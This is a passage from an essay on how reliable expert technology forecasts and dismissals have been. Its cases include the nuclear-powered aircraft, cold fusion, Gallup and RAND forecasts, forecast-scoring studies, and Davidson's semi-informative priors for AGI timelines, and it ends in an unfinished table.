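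Mumgaard says his company is turning "what once was impossible into inevitable". He may be right, but people have been confident about fusion before, and a company raising money has reasons to sound confident. If the first plant opens in 2035, controlled fusion will have taken eighty years to produce electricity, four times as long as Bhabha allowed for finding the method.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

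The United States spent fifteen years and just over a billion dollars trying to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft, but never built a prototype. *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traces the program's history.

A bomber with a reactor was attractive because it could stay in the air for days and reach any target in the world from an American base. In General Electric's design, air entered a jet engine, passed through the reactor instead of a flame, and left at high speed as hot exhaust. Pratt & Whitney worked on a version in which liquid metal carried the heat from the reactor to the engine.

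The Air Force began studying nuclear-powered flight in 1946. Two years later the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American reactors, had the Massachusetts Institute of Technology review the idea. The resulting Lexington Report found a "strong probability" that some version could succeed, given enough money and skilled people. The reviewers expected it to take at least a billion dollars and fifteen years, and warned that guided missiles might have made the bomber obsolete by then.

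That endorsement came with unusually good warnings, but the Air Force focused mainly on the endorsement. Charles Wilson, who became secretary of defense in 1953, later said that even if everything had worked perfectly, the result would have been "a bum airplane". The project did its ground tests in Idaho, and Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024) opens with Wilson's remark.

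By 1949 pollsters were asking the American public about atomic planes. The people in charge kept expecting one soon:

| Year | Who made the forecast | First flight expected | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Air Force | 1952 | 5 |
| 1952 | Air Force | 1956 or 1957 | 4 to 5 |
| 1955 | General Electric | Second half of 1960 | 5 |
| 1956 | The programme's office | About 1960 | 4 |
| 1959 | The Pentagon's director of research | 1963 at the earliest | At least 4 |

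The 1947 figure comes from Idaho National Laboratory and the others from GAO. Over twelve years of work, the expected date moved back eleven years.

The engineers did run jet engines on reactor heat on the ground. Between 1955 and 1957, a converted B-36 bomber made 47 flights with a small working reactor on board to study the radiation. The plane still flew on its ordinary engines, and 12 tons of lead and rubber shielded the crew compartment.

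Those 12 tons were the main problem. Each extra layer of shielding of a given thickness cuts the radiation by about half, so twenty layers cut it to roughly a millionth. A reactor with half the power needs only one layer fewer, so even a small reactor needs a heavy shield. The weight is a serious problem for an aircraft but hardly matters to a ship, and the submarine *Nautilus* put to sea on nuclear power in January 1955.

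To save weight, the designers of the nuclear-powered aircraft put part of the shield around the reactor and part around the crew. Then a test reactor gave off more gamma radiation than they had expected, and Idaho National Laboratory explains that this meant adding weight again. A heavier aircraft needed more thrust, which required a hotter reactor than the materials of the day could easily withstand.

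In May 1959 scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission judged that reactor technology was good enough to power an experimental aircraft. In July the Pentagon's director of research complained that the programme had spent most of its money on reaching flight early rather than on a better reactor, and that the resulting aircraft would "just barely fly". The two judgements are compatible, because a nuclear aircraft was probably possible but a useful one was not close.

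Meanwhile missiles had taken over the weapon's job, which helped to end it even though a panel of experts had endorsed it. The Air Force had begun its ballistic missile programme in 1946 as well, only months after Vannevar Bush, a leading expert, told senators not to expect accurate long-range rockets for many years.

GAO also blamed the programme's management. The programme had eight successive objectives between 1952 and 1961, one of which lasted about two months. It built an $8 million test facility in Idaho that had been used only for storage by October 1962. GAO doubted that such a complex project could succeed without more stable goals, but it did not examine whether the changes were justified. The Air Force replied that the goals had changed because estimates of the technology and the need for it had changed. Steadier management might have produced a flight, but it would not have solved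 the problems of heavy shielding and competition from fast missiles.

On 28 March 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to end the nuclear aircraft project. He called the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future "still very remote", and said the first experimental flight alone would cost at least another billion dollars. The government could afford a nuclear aircraft but no longer had a use for one. Two months later Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing, which cost about 25 times as much as the whole aircraft programme.

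A sister project, Project Pluto, helps to separate the two causes. It aimed to build a nuclear ramjet for an unmanned missile, so it had no crew to shield. *Pluto* (1964), published in Air & Space Forces Magazine that July, reported that the project had met or beaten essentially all its technical and budget goals over ten years but was on the verge of collapse. The magazine favoured the project and may have overstated its success. The Pentagon still cancelled it that month, because ballistic missiles could already do the missile's job.

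### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, two chemists at the University of Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, told a press conference that they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen. The current drove deuterium into a palladium electrode, and they reported more heat than the electricity could account for.

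In April, *Fusion claims have been made before*, an article in the Deseret News, reminded readers in Utah of ZETA. Physicists who doubted the new claim had better reasons than that earlier embarrassment. Nuclei repel each other at room temperature just as they do in the Sun, and deuterium nuclei are no closer together inside palladium than in deuterium gas.

The missing radiation was an even bigger problem. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time. Given the known average energy per fusion, one watt of heat from this reaction would come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second. Anyone standing a metre away without shielding would receive a fatal dose within about an hour. Pons and Fleischmann survived, so either their heat did not come from fusion or it came from a kind of fusion that nobody had observed.

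Other laboratories immediately tried to repeat the experiment, but Ball recalls in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that the chemists had revealed so little about their method that others had to guess much of it. A few groups announced successes that turned out to be false alarms. In November 1989 a panel advising the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive, and most scientists stopped looking.

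The researchers who failed to replicate cold fusion might have stopped too soon. A failed replication means little if the conditions were wrong. Researchers at SRI International, who kept working through the 1990s, saw extra heat only when they packed the palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* describes how hard it is to keep the metal in that state long enough to measure anything reliably.

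Google paid about $10 million to have cold fusion re-examined, according to *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research; Results Still Negative*. Scientists at several universities and a national laboratory spent years developing better ways to load palladium with hydrogen and to measure small amounts of heat. They also tested claims about heated metal powders and electrical discharges. Curtis Berlinguette and his colleagues reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) that they found no evidence of the effect. They thought continued scepticism was justified, but argued that nobody could rule cold fusion out entirely until someone had tested the right conditions properly.

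The dismissal of cold fusion was better supported than most that held up. The sceptics had a physical argument, that the neutrons expected from fusion were missing, and a well-funded team later looked for the effect, hoping to find it, and didn't. Berlinguette's group published more work in *Nature* in 2025, but that experiment fired deuterium into palladium at high speed and used far more energy than it released, so it doesn't change the status of the 1989 claim.

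Perpetual motion machines have not arrived either, but they don't belong in the table. A machine that gives out more energy than it takes in would break the law of conservation of energy, to which no experiment has found an exception. Inventors have proposed such machines for centuries, so including them could add hundreds of correct dismissals and make experts look more reliable. Those dismissals would not help us judge an engineer's claim that something physically possible is too hard to build.

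### What set the cases apart

The next table compares seven of the cases as they stood at the time of the judgement, because hindsight can make it seem that the successes had something the failures lacked.

| Technology and year | Known mechanism | Precedent in nature | Progress so far | Sponsor | Arrived within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1901 | Yes | Birds | Gliders and unmanned models flew | Modest | Yes |
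| Nuclear energy, 1933 | No | Radioactivity, the Sun | Loss of 15 million to one | None | Yes |
| Crewed spaceflight, 1936 | Yes | None | Small rockets flew | None | Yes |
| Nuclear submarine, about 1949 | Yes | None | Reactors ran | US Navy | Yes |
| Nuclear aircraft, 1948 | Yes | None | Reactors ran | US Air Force | No |
| Fusion power, 1958 | Yes | The Sun | Far too cold | Several governments | No |
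| Cold fusion, 1989 | No | None | Nothing others could repeat | Small | No |

No other column matches the last one in every case. A perfect match across seven hand-picked cases might have been luck anyway, but the exceptions are informative.

Whether a technology had a *known mechanism* was easy to check at the time. The lack of one is a good reason to expect a delay, but a poor guide to how long the delay will last. Physicists had no mechanism for atomic power in 1933 and had one five years later, whereas cold fusion has lacked one since 1989.

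*A precedent in nature* shows that no physical law forbids a technology, but it is much weaker evidence that people can build it. A glider's wing works much like a soaring bird's, but a fusion plant cannot work like the Sun, which holds its fuel together by its own weight and burns it so slowly that a cubic metre of its core gives off less heat than the same volume of human bodies. The human brain is a precedent for human-level AI. It is strong evidence that such AI is possible in principle, but it does not show how closely a machine would have to copy the brain, or when anyone will manage to build one.

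Measured progress is the most useful of the four, provided that people measure the right thing. In July 1959 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission could truthfully report consistent progress on the aircraft's reactor, but the first flight was no closer than it had been in 1947. Anyone who had written down the promised dates could have seen the problem by 1956. Fusion researchers measured the right thing and made real but slow progress, and how far they have left to go depends on whether the aim is a Q of 1 or a plant that pays for itself. In 1958 outsiders could not have known that ZETA's neutrons were misleading, because Harwell's own physicists had not yet found out.

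Funding was the hardest thing to foresee. Nobody was paying for crewed spaceflight in 1936 or for a reactor in 1933, and it took the Second World War and then the Cold War to change that. The nuclear aircraft had a rich sponsor for fifteen years, but the sponsor lost interest because of a rival weapon. To predict either outcome, a forecaster would have had to predict politics and competing technologies as well as the technology itself.

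### How the horizon moves cases between cells

The table below marks a judgement as right if events up to the thirty-year limit agreed with it. That limit is arbitrary, and changing it would move some cases to different cells.

| Judgement | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb against flight, 1901 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Woolley against space rockets with crews, 1936 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
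| Bickerton against escaping the Earth's gravity, 1926 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Babbage's biographer against his computer, about 1883 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The Lexington Report for nuclear aircraft, 1948 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| *Nature* for controlled fusion, 1958, if ignition counts | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Physicists against cold fusion, 1989 | Right | Right | Not until 2059 |

Bickerton, the chemist who forgot that a rocket leaves its fuel behind, is the awkward case. His argument was already wrong when he made it in 1926, but the first probe to escape the Earth's gravity left in January 1959, 33 years later, so he counts as right under a thirty-year rule. Someone who accepted his argument and planned for thirty years without such a probe would have planned correctly.

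The definition of arrival matters as much as the number of years allowed. With a limit of seventy years, fusion counts as having arrived only if a laser shot in a laboratory qualifies. If the test is electricity on the grid, fusion has not yet arrived. The classification of the nuclear aircraft depends on which forecast is used. It is a failed endorsement if counted from the Lexington Report, but a dismissal that has held up for 65 years if counted from Kennedy's 1961 message.

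A fair count would therefore need to define arrival and set a deadline for it in advance, and leave out recent forecasts. With a thirty-year deadline, nobody can yet judge a dismissal made after 1996 unless the technology has already arrived. This excludes most of what experts have said about modern AI.

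## Forecasts recorded before the outcome was known

Many of the forecasts recorded in advance come from a few pollsters and research groups, who wrote down their questions, usually with a deadline, decades before anyone could know the answers. Pollsters put the same question to a whole sample and keep every answer, so they can't pick people for having been wrong, as collectors of famous quotations do.

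When a list of questions is written before the outcomes are known, nobody can slant it towards failures or successes. The questions can still be unrepresentative, because pollsters ask about whatever is in the news.

### What Americans expected in 1949

In late 1949, Gallup asked Americans about the next fifty years. Just the Social Facts (2010), a blog about old surveys, gives the wording of the questions and the answers.

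| In the next 50 years | Yes | No | Don't know | By the end of 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cure for cancer | 89% | 7% | 4% | No general cure |
| Trains and airplanes run with atomic power | 64% | 21% | 15% | No nuclear aircraft or locomotives |
| Men in rockets reach the Moon or Mars | 16% | 69% | 14% | Moon in 1969 |

The majority was too hopeful about two of the three technologies and too doubtful about the third. Its hopes for atomic power had some basis, since the US Air Force was already paying for work on a nuclear aircraft.

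Even these simple questions are hard to score. By 1999 doctors could cure most children with leukaemia but few people with pancreatic cancer, so "a cure for cancer" had arrived only for some patients. French electric trains drew most of their power from nuclear plants, though probably few people in 1949 had that in mind.

The exact wording of the Moon question is uncertain. *Would you go to the moon?*, a CNN article by Edwards-Levy on the polling archives, puts the "yes" share at 15% and mentions only the Moon. She may have shortened the question, or Gallup may have asked it in two forms. It makes little difference, because adding Mars could only make "yes" a safer answer, and chance alone would often produce a one-point gap in a sample of 1,500 people.

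The 16% is the share of people who thought a Moon landing more likely than not, which is easy to mistake for the probability the public gave it. The poll didn't measure how sure the others were that a landing wouldn't happen. Someone who gave it a 40% chance would have answered "no". If every American had given it that chance, Gallup would have recorded no "yes" answers, even though the public took the idea seriously.

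Gallup asked about the Moon several more times:

| Year | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Moon or Mars within 50 years? | 16% yes, 69% no |
| 1954 | Moon by the end of the century? | 38% yes |
| 1957 | How long until people reach the Moon? | About 40% said within roughly 25 years, 14% "never, silly" |
| 1965 | Moon within 20 years? | 59% yes, 31% no |

The figures for 1954 and 1965 come from Monmouth University's *Space Travel in the 21st Century*, which accompanied a newer poll. For 1957, Gallup reports that Americans expected the journey to happen in 20 years. That can't be the median of everyone it asked, because fewer than half named a date within 25 years. Gallup presumably left out the people who said "never" or gave no date.

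Public opinion lagged behind events. The "yes" share more than doubled between 1949 and 1954, while rockets were climbing higher. In 1965, four years before the moon landing, astronauts were already orbiting Earth and Congress was spending billions of dollars a year on Apollo, yet almost a third of Americans still did not expect a landing by 1985.

Edwards-Levy reports that in 1969 Gallup asked what the world would be like in 1990. Despite the space program's successes, only 18% expected people to be living on the Moon, while 70% expected a cure for cancer.

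Just the Social Facts counts the most common answer as right on six of the twelve questions Gallup asked in late 1949 and wrong on the other six. Several of the correct answers were predictions of no change. For example, most people did not expect a woman president, or the government to take over the banks or big industries. But the polls recorded the public's views, and the argument from past dismissals is about experts' views.

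### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

*The Next Thirty-Three Years* (Kahn and Wiener, 1967) listed a hundred areas in which innovation would "almost certainly occur" by 2000. The list includes business computers and two-way pocket phones, but also programmed dreams, individual flying platforms and artificial moons for lighting the ground at night. Kahn and Wiener said they included the last fifty items partly to show how easily anyone could produce such a list.

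In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright counted about 45% of the hundred forecasts as accurate. Muehlhauser (2016) explains Albright's method in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Eight judges with scientific backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 2 for a good prediction that had come true and 3 for "not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

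The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation (which was on the list twice), digging and mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. If 20 of the hundred forecasts were in computing and communication, only about 36% of the other 80 were correct. Albright thought the difference came from trends that were already visible in 1967. Computers and communications had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, so forecasters could extrapolate from that, but they had no such trend to work from for hibernation.

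The economist John Kay (1998) argued in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone projecting the pace of change in materials, transport and medicine from 1966 would have expected far more than happened, and that only electronics moved faster. He added that automated grocery stores, which had been forecast, were technically feasible but that nobody wanted them.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that a responsible expert could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser thinks they probably expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to arrive, whereas about 45 did. He also considers a milder reading, in which "great likelihood" meant a 65 to 90% chance. Untrained people do much better on general-knowledge questions. When they say they are 90% sure, they are right 70 to 80% of the time.

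His best evidence for the harsher reading is their second list, which contains 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", meaning odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances of 17% to 83%. If the hundred were more likely than that, each must have had a chance above 83%.

Muehlhauser still thinks it is hard to say how good the forecasts were. Many are vague, and the judges disagreed most about the vaguest, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could hardly have turned out wrong. Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for each item, and they wrote that their book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future. Whether 45% is a good score depends on how likely the hundred innovations seemed in 1967, and nobody asked other experts at the time.

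The score also depends heavily on who is judging. Rantanen (2007) judged that only about 20 of the hundred had happened by 2000, less than half of Albright's total.

### RAND's panels of experts

Three years before Kahn and Wiener's list, RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, tried a more careful method. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts, and 82 replied. Half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The respondents formed six panels, on science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons.

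The method, called Delphi, replaces a meeting with a series of questionnaires, so that a persuasive speaker can't sway the room and nobody has to defend an opinion in public. On the science panel it worked in four rounds, about two months apart:

1. The experts suggested breakthroughs that the world needed and might achieve within fifty years. The organisers reduced these to 49.
2. Each expert gave the probability that each breakthrough would arrive in each of several periods. From these the organisers worked out the year by which that expert thought it had a 50% chance of having arrived, and then took the median for the panel.
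3. The organisers told the panel where it broadly agreed and asked people with very different dates to explain themselves.
4. They passed on the reasons for the minority view and asked for dates again.

The panelists agreed more with each round, but their median date could change by decades. Their median for the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 within a few months, so those dates can't have rested on much evidence. Gordon and Helmer suspected that clearer wording had narrowed the range of answers, but they were unsure what had moved the medians.

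The next table gives eight forecasts that are clear enough to check. The range covers the middle half of the experts' answers, so it shows how much they disagreed, not how uncertain each expert was.

| Development | Median year | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People land on the Moon and return | Between 1968 and 1970 | Narrow | 1969 |
| Global satellite communication | 1968 | 1967 to 1970 | 1969 |
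| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980 to 2000 | Not by late 2026 |
| Control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987 to 2000 | Not by late 2026 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983 to 2000 | Not by late 2026 |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990 to 2010 | First clear success in 2000 |
| Commercial travel by ballistic rocket | 2000 | 1985 to never | Not by late 2026 |
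| Extending intelligence by linking brain and computer | 2010 or 2020, depending on the panel | 1990 or earlier to 2600 or later | Not by late 2026 |

Three of the eight items arrived within about a year of the panels' median date, and the other five still have not arrived decades later. The median is an even-odds date, so about half of a well-calibrated panel's items should arrive by then. At most two of these eight did, and satellite communication came a year late. That suggests overconfidence, but a well-calibrated panel would get two or fewer by chance about one time in seven, and the eight were not chosen at random from the panels' lists.

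The space panel dated the Moon landing almost exactly, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the existing space programme's firm timetable. But it also wrongly expected a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and people on Mars by 2000. Nobody had yet agreed to pay for any of these projects. The American public judged better in 1969, when most did not expect people to be living on the Moon by 1990.

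Forecasts of world population are easier to score than forecasts of inventions, because there is little dispute about what is being counted. RAND's panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, well below what a simple projection of past growth would have given. Kahn and Wiener expected 6.4 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the panel's forecast was about 1 billion too low and Kahn and Wiener's was about 0.3 billion too high. As with computers, the forecasters who stayed closer to a steady trend did better.

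The automation panel sometimes predicted that advances in computing would come later than they did. It forecast that in the twenty-first century newspapers and magazines would be sent electronically to homes and printed there, but by the mid-1990s readers could already print newspapers from the web.

### Why the scores run from 14% to 76%

Later studies report very different success rates for technology forecasts, largely because they use different rules. The most favourable is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and the average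 was 0.76.

A forecast counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the developed world, a prototype had passed its final tests, a company was selling the system, or somebody was using it, even experimentally. This is close to the test for *arrival* and much easier to pass than a test of widespread use.

Some of Kott and Perconti's other choices also affected the score. They left out statements too vague to assess, which made the rest easier to judge but may also have removed some of the forecasters' weakest work. They also removed caveats, so that "might be possible if research succeeds" became "will be available", which is harsh on careful forecasters. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti settled on a score themselves instead of averaging, and gave more weight to the judges who knew the field best. They published in 2018, two years before the deadline.

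Forecasts about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar gap in a list from thirty years earlier. Kott and Perconti say the reasons are far from obvious. If Albright is right that forecasters did well where they could extend a trend in cost and capability, forecasts of human-level AI would share that advantage only if they had a trend that measures progress towards the goal, not simply because AI runs on computers.

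The lowest success rate comes from a study by Fye and colleagues (2013), which Kott and Perconti describe. Forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39% of the time, and those for eleven years or more only 14%. But Fye's team counted a forecast as a success only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, so an event predicted in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013.

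Whether a forecast counts as a success can depend on the scoring rule. In a 1957 Gallup poll, Americans expected a Moon landing in 20 years. Under Fye's rule, that forecast failed because the landing came in 1969, before the rule's window of 1971 to 1983. It would count as a success under a rule that required only that the landing happen by the predicted date.

| Study | Years ahead | What counts as success | Result |
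|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 | Judges call it a good prediction that came true by 2000 | 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 29 | A working system exists by 2020 | 0.76 on average |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The event falls close to the predicted year | 14% |

The studies do not contradict one another, because experts can be fairly good at predicting what engineers will be able to build within a few decades and still be bad at predicting when. Predicting when is harder, and it is what anyone who names a year for human-level AI is doing, so Fye's figure is the relevant one. However, that figure comes mostly from forecasts that looked less than twenty years ahead. Fye's team excluded longer forecasts as outliers, and Kott and Perconti found hardly any other studies that had scored them.

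These scores also don't count the inventions a forecaster failed to predict. A forecaster who names ten inventions that arrive and misses a hundred others gets a perfect score. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, since an army can lose a war to a weapon that nobody predicted. Gordon and Helmer likewise wrote that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs. A list like RAND's made in 1933 might well have left out nuclear fission.

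### When experts said no

Most of these forecasts were that something would happen, but a few were that something would not happen, or not for a very long time.

RAND's space and science panels gave eleven items a median date of 2500 or later, or "never". The items include a military force on the Moon, fleets of warships orbiting the Sun, a spacecraft driven by a series of nuclear explosions, pills that protect against radiation, and communication by telepathy. More than sixty years later, none of the eleven has arrived.

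None of the eleven dismissed items arrived, but eleven is a small sample. Even if 24% of such items were going to arrive within sixty years, there would be a one-in-twenty chance that none of these eleven would. Politics also helped some of the dismissals turn out right. The panel doubted that anyone would build a fleet of crewed bombers in orbit, and in 1967 the great powers signed a treaty against putting nuclear weapons there.

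The automation panel did worse. It was wrong by at least eleven years about something that governments badly wanted. It ranked "centralized (possibly random) wire tapping" last of its 25 items, behind one that it expected in 2024, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that American and British intelligence agencies were already collecting communications in bulk.

RAND's tables omit a larger set of dismissals. The weapons panel proposed 58 systems, and the organisers dropped 26 because most of the panel thought they were infeasible, ineffective, or both. Those 26 would be more useful here than the remaining 32 if somebody identified which ones the panel thought were infeasible, rather than only ineffective.

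Kahn and Wiener's list of 25 "less likely" innovations is closer to ordinary scepticism. It includes "true" artificial intelligence, practical fusion power, room-temperature superconductors and automated highways. On a strict reading, few if any of the 25 had arrived by 2000, whereas even the lowest odds Kahn and Wiener gave implied about four. They also listed ten "far-out" possibilities, such as interstellar travel and anti-gravity, none of which arrived.

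Kahn and Wiener were overconfident about both their very likely and their less likely items, but they ranked the two groups correctly. About 45% of the very likely items arrived, compared with a much smaller share of the less likely ones. Their ranking was informative even though their probabilities were badly off, which is some evidence that expert doubts about technology have predictive value.

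Some of the military forecasts also said that a technology would not be available. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst, predicted that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground vehicles or aircraft by 2020. Kott and Perconti averaged these forecasts with the rest. Their rule makes such forecasts easy to refute, because a single experimental system in any developed country can be enough.

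The most balanced record comes from mental health care. In 1981 researchers described 18 possible developments in the field, and experts predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) found that five of the 18 predictions were wrong. Someone tossing a coin would do as well about one time in twenty. Kott and Perconti, who report the study, do not say how the five errors were divided, so the experts could have been wrong about anywhere from none to five of the nine developments they ruled out.

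| Dismissals or doubts | Number | Arrived |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 1964: 2500 or later, or never | 11 | None by late 2026 |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967: "less likely" | 25 | Few if any by 2000 |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967: "far-out" | 10 | None by 2000 |
| Mental health care, 1981: will not happen | 9 | Between none and five by 2011 |

Dismissals were right much more often in these records than in Clarke's stories, partly because many of the items were extravagant. It takes little expertise to doubt telepathy or a war fleet around the Sun, so counting such cases makes the experts' record look better than it should, as counting perpetual motion machines would. Almost nothing on these lists resembles the machine Newcomb dismissed, which several engineers were already trying to build. The experts of the 1960s also didn't dismiss thinking machines. RAND's automation panel expected computers with high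 IQs by 2000, and Kahn and Wiener gave "true" artificial intelligence a chance of at least one in six.

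## Models that turn the historical record into a yearly probability

Albright's 45% and the other scores describe whole lists of inventions. A forecaster estimating the yearly probability of human-level AI has only one case, in which researchers have tried for decades and not yet succeeded. Statisticians have an old rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

### Laplace's rule of succession

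The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, even after only three days. Laplace instead treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. He took every value of that chance between 0 and 1 to be equally likely at the start, and worked out how each result should change the estimate:

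chance of success in the next trial = (successes so far + 1) ÷ (trials so far + 2)

The rule works as if the observer had already seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before starting to count.

Each year of AI research that ends without human-level AI counts as a failed trial. Researchers usually date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so there had been 64 failures by 2020, and the rule put the chance for the next year at 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. The numbers in the middle cancel, which leaves 65/81, or about 80%, so the rule gives human-level AI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

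Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), makes this calculation in order to reject it. Davidson defines AGI as human-level AI that costs no more than a person doing the same task.

His main complaint is that Laplace's formula starts too high, giving a chance of 1/2 before any trials. Someone who applied it at Dartmouth in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast, and a person could have known this at the time without knowing anything about AI.

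The answer also depends on how long a trial lasts, which should not matter. The chance of success in the first ten years is 91% with one-year trials, 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success in the first year, or other unit, of effort. Laplace's rule fixes it at 1/2, and Davidson's central value is 1/300.
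- The number of *virtual successes* is the number of imaginary successes before counting begins. The fewer there are, the faster each failure lowers the estimate. Laplace used one, and so does Davidson in most of his calculations.
- The start date is when failures begin to count, usually 1956.
- The definition of a trial can be a year, or a given increase in research or computing.

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/X and n failures so far, the next trial has a 1/(X + n) chance of succeeding. Multiplying the chances of failure for m trials in a row makes most of the terms cancel, as they did for Laplace, and leaves a simple formula:

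chance of success within the next m trials = m / (X − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule sets X to 2, so the formula gives 16/(1 + 64 + 16), or 20%, as before. If X is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures, and the chance for the following ten years will be 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%. This is lower than 4.2% mainly because it covers ten years instead of sixteen. The six extra failures lower the chance for the next year only from 1/364 to 1/370.

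| First-trial probability | Even odds of success within | 2021 to 2036, as seen from 2020 | 2027 to 2036, if 2026 ends without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 2,999 years | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the result. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide from a group that studies trends in AI, mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which is the chance by 2036. A first-year chance of 4% would give about 15% by 2036.

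The table also shows that decades of failure, often cited as a reason AGI can't be near, are strong evidence against the early optimists but add almost nothing to the case of someone who always expected AGI to take centuries. Someone who started with a yearly probability of 1/2 should have cut it to 1/66 by 2020, while someone who started at 1/1000 should have cut it only to 1/1064. A very low forecast in this model therefore has to come mostly from the starting assumption.

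The number of virtual successes and the start date matter less. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century of research fails, the yearly chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/1100 with a tenth of one, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson thinks the estimate falls too fast with a tenth and too slowly with ten, and he prefers a value between a half and one. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, using a half instead of one lowers the estimate only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

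The forecast rises to 4.8% with a start date of 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may need. A sceptic could argue for a much earlier start, because people have tried to automate their work since civilisation began. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would cut the forecast to 0.2%, but people invented far less in an average ancient year than in a modern one. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as about 139 modern years, and the forecast is 3.1%.

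### Counting researchers or computing power

A year in which ten people work on AI is a weaker attempt at AGI than a year in which 20,000 do, so Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years of work on AI. He uses a percentage because he does not know even roughly how much work AGI will take, and so gives each doubling of the total the same initial chance of being enough.

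To convert years into these trials, he takes as normal the growth in the number of researchers in the United States, which was about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year in the two decades before his report, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half normal years. The 64 failures become about 159, the 16 years still to come become about 40, and the formula gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

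Faster growth raises the forecast even though it multiplies past failures and future attempts by the same factor, because the 299 in the formula stays fixed. Those 299 years represent the initial belief that AGI is hard, and they count for less as the numbers of failures and attempts grow.

In a third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson compares computation with research effort using an OpenAI study. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of computation. On that basis, a tenfold increase in computation counts as about 11 normal years.

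By 2020 the largest computation had grown tenfold almost 18 times since 1956. The price of computing had fallen by a factor of 100 billion, and the largest budget had gone from an assumed $1 to about $4.6 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. Davidson expected the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036 and considered two budgets for that year:

| Largest budget by 2036 | Normal years before 2020 | Normal years from 2020 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
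|---|---|---|---|
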